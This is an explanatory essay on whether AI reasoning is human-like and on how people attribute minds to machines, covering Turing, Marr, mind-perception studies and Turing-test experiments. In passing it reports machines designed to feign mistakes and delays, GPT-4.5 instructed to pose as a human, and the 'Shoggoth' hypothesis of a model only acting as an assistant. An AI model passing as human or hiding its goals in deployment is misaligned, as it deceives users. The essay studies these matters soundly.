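# Human-like and non-human reasoning in AI, and how people recognise machine thought they do not understand

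## What would make a machine's reasoning human-like or non-human?

Reasoning means getting from given information to a new conclusion or action through intermediate steps, whether or not anyone puts the steps into words. By this definition, many computer programs reason. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now solve hard problems in mathematics, programming and science, and their steps may or may not resemble the ones a person would take. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed what people now call the Turing test and, almost immediately afterwards, raised the question of whether this resemblance matters.

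### Turing's game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator has to say which of two hidden partners is human. Typing prevents voice and appearance from influencing the interrogator, so that only intellectual abilities count.

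Turing considered an objection to his imitation game that he called very strong. A machine might do "something which ought to be described as thinking" that is very different from what a person does, and lose the game for that reason. Similarly, a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing replied that if somebody does build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, the objection need not trouble us.

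That answer suits Turing's purpose. He wanted to know whether some imaginable digital computer could do well, and one clear success would settle that, while a failure would prove nothing. But his test cannot detect a machine that thinks in an unfamiliar way and fails, and a machine that passes has to hide whatever is unfamiliar about it. Turing recognised this second problem, noting that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in sums, so its programmers would have it make mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105,621. The correct total is 105,721, but Turing does not comment on the error.

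The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, illustrated this limitation with a parable. On a Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify that a machine can fly only if they can never tell it from a real seagull on radar screens. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this Seagull Test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers correctly insist that failing proves nothing, but their test only identifies things that fly like a Nordic seagull. French argued that Turing's test likewise identifies intelligence as humans practise it. He also predicted that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, since an interrogator could ask how plausible "Flugly" sounds as a child's name for a teddy bear and compare the reply with a poll of people.

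Recent results support the moral better than French's prediction. Cameron Jones, Ben Bergen and their co-workers had interrogators chat with a human being and a language model (a program that writes text) at the same time, for five minutes or, in a repeat of the study, fifteen. The university's account of the work, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports that interrogators picked OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when they had not. The model was the same in both conditions, so a score that doubles with such an instruction can hardly measure how well it reasons. A few minutes of chat is an easier test than the polls French had in mind, so his prediction may still hold for a stricter version. Bergen partly attributes the models' success to their making mistakes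 as a person would, and thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Rapaport (2026) records in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people still disagree about whether language models have passed, and about what a pass would show.

### Answers, method and machinery

The imitation game examines a machine's answers, but a machine can also resemble a person in the method it uses to reach them or in the physical thing that carries out the method, and it can resemble a person in any one of these without resembling a person in the others. Cognitive scientists usually draw this distinction in the terms of the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, described four levels, but by 1982 he had settled on three. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation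 level is the hardware or tissue that carries out the procedure. Marr illustrated them with a cash register, an example summarised in the teaching notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computational level of a cash register is the laws of addition, such as the rule that adding zero changes nothing. Its algorithmic level is the schoolroom procedure of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, and its implementation level is wires and transistors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the three levels to present-day AI.

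Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 shows how reasoning can match at one level and differ at another. One way is to keep a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), which reaches 5,050 after 99 additions. Another is to pair the numbers from the two ends, 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on to 50 with 51. Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 101, and 50 × 101 = 5,050. The same reasoning gives n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to any n. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell which method produced it.

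Other evidence can sometimes distinguish the running total from the pairing method. Summing the numbers up to 1,000,000 takes 999,999 additions with a running total but still only one multiplication with pairing, so the time taken is a clue. Mistakes can also be a clue. When summing to 100, someone who skips 37 in the running total will answer 5,013, and someone who counts 49 pairs instead of 50 will answer 4,949. Psychologists have long used such evidence to study people's reasoning. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) describes an experiment in which people had to decide whether two pictured objects differed only by a rotation or by a rotation and a reflection. The time they took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the objects, which suggests that they were mentally rotating one of them, though Marr noted that this interpretation was controversial.

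Traces of this kind may also reveal nothing about the process that produced them. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number.

The same method can run on very different machinery. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, gives the example of a sorting procedure that could run as Python code on a MacBook, run as C++ on a PC, or be carried out by a person with a stack of index cards. Turing dismissed the importance people attached to the fact that computers and nervous systems both use electricity. He pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer designed in the nineteenth century, would have been entirely mechanical. He thought anyone looking for similarities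 should look for "mathematical analogies of function" rather than physical likeness.

So a laptop that keeps a running total from 1 to 100 has a human answer, a human method and non-human machinery. A laptop that uses the pairs also has a human method, since people use both. People do most things in more than one way, so calling a method non-human means claiming that it falls outside the whole range of what people do. This is harder to show than that the method differs from one's own. Whether the method is any good is a separate question. Edge's short essay *Don't Be A Chauvinist About Thinking* discusses the common complaint that computers merely use brute force, and whether brute force is an alternative to thinking or a reason to widen the idea of it. It warns equally against the opposite mistake of treating the way computers work now as the model for all thought.

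### What a language model does

Most of the current debate about machine reasoning concerns language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, it picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The computation happens in a neural network, which has many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on.

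Large models have billions of weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. Developers start with random weights, run the network on enormous amounts of text, and compare its predictions with the words that follow. An automatic procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the network predicts human writing well. Developers then train it further, for example on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Training can produce weights that let the model add without anyone writing down a method for addition, so finding out how it adds takes research.

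Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and warned that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

As a model processes an input, the units in its network compute numbers called activations. The model computes new activations for each input, using the same weights. When a pattern in the activations tracks some distinction and the model uses that pattern in its computation, researchers call the pattern a representation. People can interpret the geometry of some representations. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) cite the standard early example, from Word2Vec, a program that assigned a list of numbers to every word. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

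A model can also write out intermediate steps before its final answer, and this text is called its chain of thought. Asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, a model might write that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, then answer 5,050. Writing the steps can help the model reach the answer because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, much as notes save a person from holding everything in their head. But the model also uses activations to produce each word, and it can carry out steps in those activations without writing them down. A chain of thought that mentions pairs is therefore some evidence that the model paired the numbers, but it is far from proof.

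A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, typically by rewarding correct final answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, training does not specifically favour the steps a person would take.

In Marr's terms, the machinery of a language model is plainly non-human, because computer chips do the arithmetic even though the network is called "neural". The answers often sound human, as one would expect of a system that learned from human writing. Neither fact shows whether the model's method of reasoning is human-like. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* proposes to study that method with the tools of cognitive psychology, a field that has always had to infer methods it could not observe directly.

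### Performance and competence

Any such inference has to allow for the difference between performance, what a system does on a given test, and competence, what it can do under suitable conditions. A tired bookkeeper who gets a sum wrong can still add. Turing's game-playing machine would perform below its competence because it is designed to make errors.

GPT-4.5 could imitate a person convincingly once it was told what kind of person to be. Without instructions to play a character, it passed for human 36% of the time, and anyone who saw only that score would have concluded that it could not. Bergen suggests that such models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take. On this reading, the low score came from a real weakness in working out how to appear human, rather than an inability to do so.

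A program could also answer the question about 1 to 100 correctly by storing the number 5,050, but it would have done no reasoning, since no steps lead to its answer. It could not then find the sum from 1 to 101. The running total needs only one more addition to reach 5,151. The pairing method needs a small change because the middle number, 51, is left unpaired, and the sum becomes 50 pairs of 102 plus 51.

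### Four meanings of "alien"

People who find machine minds strange often call them alien, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish its uses.

The word sometimes refers to a profile of abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the phrase "alien mind" largely in this way: a system may far exceed people on some dimensions and differ from them on others, so no single scale can measure both. A system can have an unusual profile of abilities and still work by steps that people understand. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better than people at arithmetic and can do little else, but engineers understand every operation in it.

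Others ask whether a machine's goals are human-like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, whose work Pierucci and colleagues discuss, propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters and that later training selects one, the helpful assistant. If so, ordinary psychological language should describe the assistant's goals fairly well. They also describe, as a hypothesis, a rival view called the Shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On that view, the underlying model is itself an agent that only acts the part of the assistant, and its goals might be "alien or inscrutable". A goal can also be alien in the milder sense that it differs from what the developers intended but is still easy to state.

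The word can also apply to ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can grasp once somebody tells them. Pierucci and colleagues report that Artiles and colleagues describe an "alien space of science", made up of research directions that make sense but that existing research communities would probably not propose. Once such an idea is written down, scientists can test it like any other. For example, most people who add up the numbers from 1 to 100 would not think of the pairing trick, but most of them see why it works within a minute of being shown it.

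In the strongest sense, reasoning is non-human if it uses concepts that people cannot form. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a model might use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, and they call these xeno-representations. Such a distinction would have to be impossible to explain to people, rather than just missing from their vocabulary. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can still see the difference. Whether trained models contain any xeno-representations is an empirical question, as the researchers acknowledge.

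Evidence for one of these meanings does not support another. For instance, a model's uneven test scores are no reason to believe that it uses concepts humans cannot understand.

### Thinking and consciousness

None of the four meanings concerns whether a machine feels anything. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest form of this view, the only way to be sure that someone thinks is to be that person, and that people avoid the difficulty through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but did not believe that anyone had to solve it before asking whether machines could think.

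A definition of reasoning in terms of steps follows him in this, since it does not mention experience. The two questions may also depend on different levels of description. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides Marr's implementation level into three: a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. Someone who holds that consciousness requires a living body can deny that any computer is conscious and still agree that one of them added the numbers from 1 to 100 in pairs.

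## How do people decide that something else is thinking?

People can't observe each other's thinking, so they infer it from what others do and say. Philosophers call the question of what justifies this inference the problem of other minds. The traditional answer is an argument from analogy. A person knows that thinking lies behind their own words and actions, and other people have similar bodies and behave in similar ways, so other people probably think too. Turing's "polite convention" that everyone thinks lets people avoid deciding how good this argument is.

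The analogy weakens as the other thing becomes less like a person, so the judgement depends more on its behaviour. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to arrange words or other signs suitably in an unlimited range of situations. He thought that neither machines nor animals had this ability. Until recently no machine could keep up a varied conversation, so the question of what to conclude if one did had little practical importance.

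Language models can talk like people, but the resemblance has an unusual cause. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* credits Schwitzgebel and Pober with the point that these models' sophisticated behaviour derives from human behaviour. Similar minds are the most likely explanation when two people talk alike, but a model's training on human writing could also explain why it talks like a person, whether or not the underlying processes are similar. The model's words are therefore weaker evidence of human-like thought than the same words from a stranger. They are still some evidence, since a model might have to learn to reason in order to predict what people write when they reason.

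Psychologists study the more tractable question of how people judge that something thinks, intends or feels. Such a judgement is called a mind attribution, and it can be right or wrong. Anthropomorphism means crediting a non-human thing with human qualities without enough evidence.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do (summarised in Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*). Someone taking the physical stance reasons from the thing's causal mechanisms, and someone taking the design stance reasons from what it is meant to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true.

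A person playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move from the currents in its chips, but nobody could finish the calculation in time. It is far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, has noticed an undefended queen and will take it, and this prediction will usually be right.

But we learn little from this success about how the computer chose the move. A program that searches through millions of positions and one that relies on learned patterns would both take the queen. The intentional stance fits Marr's computational level and leaves the method open. It also doesn't settle whether the thing has beliefs or only behaves as if it did. Freire and colleagues treat the usefulness of "as-if" descriptions and the truth of stronger claims as separate questions, to be answered one capacity at a time.

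### Two triangles and a disc

People readily take this stance. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a silent film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the first group, 34 women, to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" by the end. The rest saw the shapes as living beings, usually people but birds in two cases, and nineteen told a connected story.

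Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to interpret the shapes as people, so the interesting result is how much the women agreed. Thirty-five described the large triangle in words such as aggressive, mean or bullying. Thirty-three thought the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. Half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more, and one saw a prisoner escaping from his executioner.

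Since the shapes had no faces, the women must have relied on movement. Heider and Simmel traced their judgements to particular motions. A sudden impact that drives one shape backwards looks like a blow, and two shapes that keep moving together seem to belong together. Later films reviewed in *When shapes are more than shapes* also used simple shapes, and conveyed rich stories in only 13 to 23 seconds.

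A recent repetition of Heider and Simmel's experiment suggests that people reliably see social meaning in moving shapes, but less strongly than the experiment's reputation implies. In *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024) showed a remake of the film to 53 people, either on a screen or through a virtual-reality headset. After the first viewing, about half of what people wrote had no social content, such as remarks that the figures were spinning. Before the second viewing, the researchers encouraged them to imagine the shapes as people, and that share fell to about a quarter. Some of the change may come from having already seen the film, but the suggestion that the shapes were people probably also led viewers to describe them in more social terms.

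People may see a bully in a piece of cardboard because a bias towards seeing agents helped our ancestors survive. Freire and colleagues attribute this evolutionary account to Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator wastes a little effort, while mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal. The account is plausible but hard to test, and it would explain only why people see too much mind in things, not why they also see too little.

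### Agency and experience

Deciding whether something has a mind also involves more than a single yes-or-no judgement. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes the best-known evidence, a 2007 study by psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. More than 2,000 people took an online survey in which they compared pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities. The characters included a five-year-old girl, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. For example, a respondent might judge whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more able to feel pain.

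The researchers averaged the ratings for each character and looked for capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together across characters. They found two groups that accounted for almost all the variation in these averages. They named one experience, which covers feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and the other agency, which covers self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. Averaging can hide differences between individual respondents, and as Chen and colleagues note, other researchers have found different dimensions, such as body, heart and mind.

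Thought is part of agency in this scheme, so people can consistently say that a machine plans but feels nothing, and this is roughly what they say. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* attributes the pattern to what people expect of machines, because people build machines to compute and plan, whereas many see feeling as a defining mark of humanity.

In another theory from 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that affect how much people anthropomorphise. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* lists them as accessible human-like knowledge, the desire to understand and control uncertain agents, and social motivation.

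The first factor matters because people know more about human beings than about almost anything else, and they rely on that knowledge when something seems similar to a person and they have no better explanation of it. They should therefore anthropomorphise a thing less when they know well how it works. The desire to understand and control should make people anthropomorphise a thing more when it is unpredictable and important to them, such as a car that will not start on the morning of an interview, and less when it does what they expect. Social motivation should make lonely people anthropomorphise more than people who have plenty of company.

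Two of these three factors concern what the observer wants. If the theory is right, the same machine can seem to have more or less of a mind depending on the observer and their recent experiences.

### What people ascribe to chatbots

Current studies of chatbots find the same division between thinking and feeling. In November 2024, Chen and colleagues asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Ratings averaged 4.60 for cognitive capacities, such as remembering or reasoning, 1.75 for emotional ones, and 1.12 for physiological ones, such as feeling tired.

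Before giving their ratings, most participants watched a video under five minutes long that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions, corresponding respectively to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. People who saw the companion video rated cognitive capacities 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional capacities 2.15, compared with 1.62. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these ratings.

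Half a point is a modest shift, and participants may have been partly repeating what they had just heard. However, the effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, and they found it again in August 2025 with 604 new participants. In that study, people who had seen the machine video were also less likely to go along with a model's answer when it contradicted itself.

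Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether the mental states people attribute to a chatbot affect how they use its advice. They asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. Ratings averaged about 59 for the ten states related to intelligence and about 12 for the ten related to experience. Participants also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer.

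Researchers gave participants advice that was attributed to ChatGPT but copied from earlier human participants. When the advice conflicted with their first guess, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice much more often, while those who credited ChatGPT with more experience took it slightly less often. The advice was right about 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first guesses, so following it did not improve their accuracy on average.

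Colombatto and Fleming published an earlier survey in 2024. The University of Waterloo reported that about two-thirds of the survey's 300 American respondents attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and that frequent users attributed more. The two-thirds figure includes anyone who chose a point above the lowest on the scale. In the 2025 study, 57% did so, but the median rating was 6 out of 100. Many of these people apparently would not rule consciousness out, but did not affirm it either.

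Researchers have also studied which features of a conversation make people more likely to attribute a mind to an AI. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a model seem conscious, though the same cue made it seem more conscious to some people and less to others. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports that people found chatbots more animate after friendly chats of about five minutes a day.

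*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's social style made almost no difference to whether users attributed a mind to it, but language models played the users. The results changed when a different model played the user, so simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones on this question.

### The ELIZA effect

People attributed minds to chatbots long before language models existed. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn parts of a user's message into the kind of reply a psychotherapist might give. Someone who mentioned their mother might get a request to say more about their family. Users still credited the program with understanding and empathy, and researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" to mean reading more into a program than its mechanisms justify.

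Technical knowledge does not reliably stop people from attributing minds to machines. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that few if any experts agreed with him, but that many ordinary users have since encountered systems that claim to have thoughts and feelings. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and intentions even to systems they acknowledge have none.

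Attributing thought to a language model may not always be another case of the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. This difference suggests that the model is doing more than ELIZA did. Freire and colleagues object that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might simply produce a stronger illusion. Both points seem right. A few dozen canned rules could not sustain a coherent conversation for an hour, but many other mechanisms could.

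### What judges look for

In Turing-test experiments, people have to say why they took something for a human. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for research volunteers. GPT-4.5 passed as human in this experiment, and interrogators had to explain each choice between their two conversation partners.

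GPT-4.5's score rose sharply when it played a 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. Its instructions were to keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops, use some slang and not pretend to know much about the world. Without the character, it was given only some background information and the goal of convincing the interrogator that it was human. The table, based on Jones and Bergen's data, gives the percentage of rounds in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

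| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with character | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, without | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, without | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The oddest result is that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o. Some interrogators may have been careless, but many who chose ELIZA as the human gave the sensible reason that it did not seem like an AI. One doubted that an AI would be so rude. They were comparing each partner with their idea of how machines behave, which came from polite modern assistants.

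Reasoning played little part in these verdicts. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often based their decisions on writing style and the flow of the conversation, by their own account. Those who chose a partner as the human because the partner didn't know something any AI should know were among the most accurate. Interrogators who said something bizarre, or tried to make the partner ignore its instructions, also did well, but few used either approach.

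The researchers delayed the machines' messages so that their speed would not reveal them as machines. They added about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing, plus time for reading and thinking, so a 20-character reply would take more than seven seconds to appear. Turing's imagined machine paused for 30 seconds over its sum, presumably for the same reason.

A quick chat with a single partner is easier to run on a large scale. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine. Random guessing would have given 50%.

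### Missing a mind that is there

Whenever interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment picked the machine as the human, they also took a real person for a machine. This happened in 185 of 254 games with GPT-4.5 in character. They had to reject one partner, so these verdicts may reflect how convincing the model was more than any doubt about the person. But people are also mistaken for machines when they are judged on their own. *Who are you?* reports that in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators judged real people, who could obviously think, to be human only 66% of the time.

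It is harder to say when a denial is mistaken in the case of machines, because there is no agreed list of what they can do. Researchers can still examine the reasons people give. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked participants whether chatbots are responsible for their actions. About 39% of the coded answers said that chatbots are just programmed code, tools that carry out predefined logic. Another 30% said that they are machines without consciousness and incapable of true understanding.

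This view may well be correct about responsibility, but it doesn't justify denying that chatbots reason. A long division program is only code, but it still reasons its way to an answer. "Predefined logic" is also a poor description of a language model, because its methods come from training. Someone who judges a machine by its material, or by whether it feels, will miss any reasoning it does.

The label "AI" may have a similar effect on how people judge a piece of text. Researchers could test this cleanly by giving two groups the same text and telling only one of them that a machine wrote it. If that group thinks less of the argument, the label must be responsible. Colombatto and colleagues told everyone that the advice came from ChatGPT, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted it more under a human name. It does show that doubts about a machine can extend to human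 work, because participants who thought ChatGPT unintelligent more often ignored advice that had actually come from a person.

People have denied thought to animals for much longer than to machines. Descartes did so because animals could not use signs as flexibly as people do. His criterion may work well for finding minds that express themselves in language, but an animal that solves a problem without words fails it, however good the solution. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* sharply contrasts animals with chatbots, which have no body and no known basis for experience but which people often describe as if they had an inner life.

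Researchers can make the same mistake with a more careful test. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* reports an experiment that measured how long monkeys looked at films in the Heider–Simmel style. People look longer at films that suggest mental states, but the monkeys did not. The researchers warned that the films imitate human social life, and that shapes which "mock" or "seduce" each other may mean nothing to a monkey. A chase might suit them better. The negative result could mean that monkeys do not attribute mental states to shapes, or that they do not recognise human ones. Assuming the first without ruling out the second risks anthropocentric bias, which is judging a non-human system by human standards without good reason and so missing abilities it has.

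### What the cues track

The women who saw a triangle in Heider and Simmel's film as a bully were wrong, because the triangle had no mind. But the two psychologists had planned a fight and a chase, and they moved the cardboard shapes by hand, one exposure at a time. Purposeful movement is good evidence that something with purposes helped cause it. In ordinary life that is usually the thing that moves, but in a film it is the film-maker.

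Fluency misleads in much the same way. For most of history, anyone who read a long and apt piece of new prose could safely infer that a person had thought it out. When the prose comes from a language model, readers can infer only that human thought shaped the writing it learned from. The model may or may not have reasoned its way to a given sentence, and readers can't tell which from fluency alone. People seem to respond to the wording anyway. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* found that, among 92 women who used a health chatbot, those who thought its messages more human-like were more likely to take it for a person, while how effective they found the messages made no difference. The sample is small, but the result fits the reasons that Jones and Bergen's interrogators gave.

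How fast a machine answers depends mostly on its hardware. A chip can run through a human method thousands of times faster than a person, and a programmer can add a pause to any answer. A single fast reply therefore doesn't show how the machine reached it. Speed gives a clue to the method only when people compare response times on problems of different sizes.

The remaining cue is resemblance to humans, which is also why the other cues work as well as they do. Humans are the only thinkers people have known well, so people look for human traits, including typos and gaps in knowledge. Anyone who relies on these signs will give too much credit to a machine that shows them without reasoning, and little credit to one that prints a correct proof at once, in formal notation and without small talk, even though it may have taken many steps to find the proof. To give the second machine the credit it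 deserves, someone would have to check the proof and find out how the machine arrived at it.

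## Where do AI systems reason like people, and where do they not?

Mistakes can reveal a method when correct answers do not. For example, the correct sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 doesn't show whether someone added them one by one or used a formula. If a language model fails on the same problems as people and gives the same wrong answers, it may share part of their method. If it fails on problems people find easy, or gives wrong answers that nobody would give, its method probably differs somewhere. Psychologists have collected human reasoning errors for decades, so researchers have many to compare with a model's.

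### Believable conclusions

An argument's validity depends only on its form, but people's judgments of validity also depend on its subject. Psychologists call this a content effect. For example, many people accept this argument as valid: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. It is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be people other than students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the form the same, but people are much less likely to accept the new argument, which concludes that some students are professors.

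Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether language models show the effect too. They wrote new problems, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to both models and people. On arguments like the one about students, both did better when the logical answer was also the believable one. The most common error for both was accepting invalid arguments that had believable conclusions.

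The researchers also used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people correctly pick the D but choose the 3 over the 7. They do much better when the cards represent customers in a bar and show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In the new experiment, people did no better than chance overall and the models generally beat them, but several models also did clearly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

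Arguments that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too, even among arguments of the same type, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. The models may have picked up the habit from human writing, which contains many bad arguments for things people already believe. Or perhaps knowledge of what the world is usually like interferes with logic in any system that learns it, in which case people and models reason partly in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, but their experiment can't rule out the first.

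The models in that experiment, such as GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are several generations old, and their human-like errors may have been a stage that newer models have passed. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, describe how Hagendorff and colleagues tested models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Small OpenAI models gave odd answers, larger ones gave the tempting answer, as people do, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct.

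### Wrong in other ways

A question that can only be answered "valid" or "invalid" leaves just one way to be wrong, so it can't reveal a mistake that no person would make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each, and let them answer in their own words. They then checked whether each wrong answer was the one psychologists had documented in people.

When the models answered wrongly, they usually did not make the known human error. GPT-4 gave 23 wrong answers out of 120, and only 5 of them were that error, compared with 26 of 79 for GPT-3.5 and 15 of 41 for Anthropic's Claude 2. The sorting was strict, since people also make slips that no textbook describes, and these would have counted as non-human too. Still, some of the answers are hard to imagine from a person. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host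 opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the last door. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think it makes no difference, because they treat the two closed doors as equally likely. A small version of Meta's Llama 2 also concluded that switching makes no difference, but it explained that the contestant will lose by staying and win by switching, so the outcome is the same either way.

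Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that a model could solve a problem on one attempt and reason illogically about it on the next. Some variation is expected because the model picks among likely words, but it makes a single answer a poor guide to what the model can do.

Comparisons with newer models are also mixed. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared the spread of people's judgements about how likely something is, where reasonable people differ, with the spread of answers from reasoning models, including Gemini 3 and Qwen 3. Pooling all the models' answers brought their spread closer to the human one, but people still matched other people better than the models did.

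The same researchers measured how much the models wrote before answering. Models wrote more about questions on which people disagreed more, with a moderate rank correlation of up to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation with the time people took to answer was weak, never above 0.25. So the models seem to detect which questions are ambiguous, but the amount they write is a poor measure of how long a person would need to think.

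Extended reasoning can also change whether a model uses evidence. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), players gather evidence over a number of rounds before making a final choice, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing. Many models without extended reasoning did about as badly after a lot of evidence as after a little. All eight set-ups with extended reasoning improved with more evidence, by 40 percentage points on average. Comparisons between people and language models therefore need to specify the kind of model and how long it had to reason.

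### Predicting what people will choose

Another way to test for resemblance is to train a model on human choices and see how well it predicts new ones. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. The journal version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports training data of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It could also predict choices in modified experiments, such as those with a new cover story.

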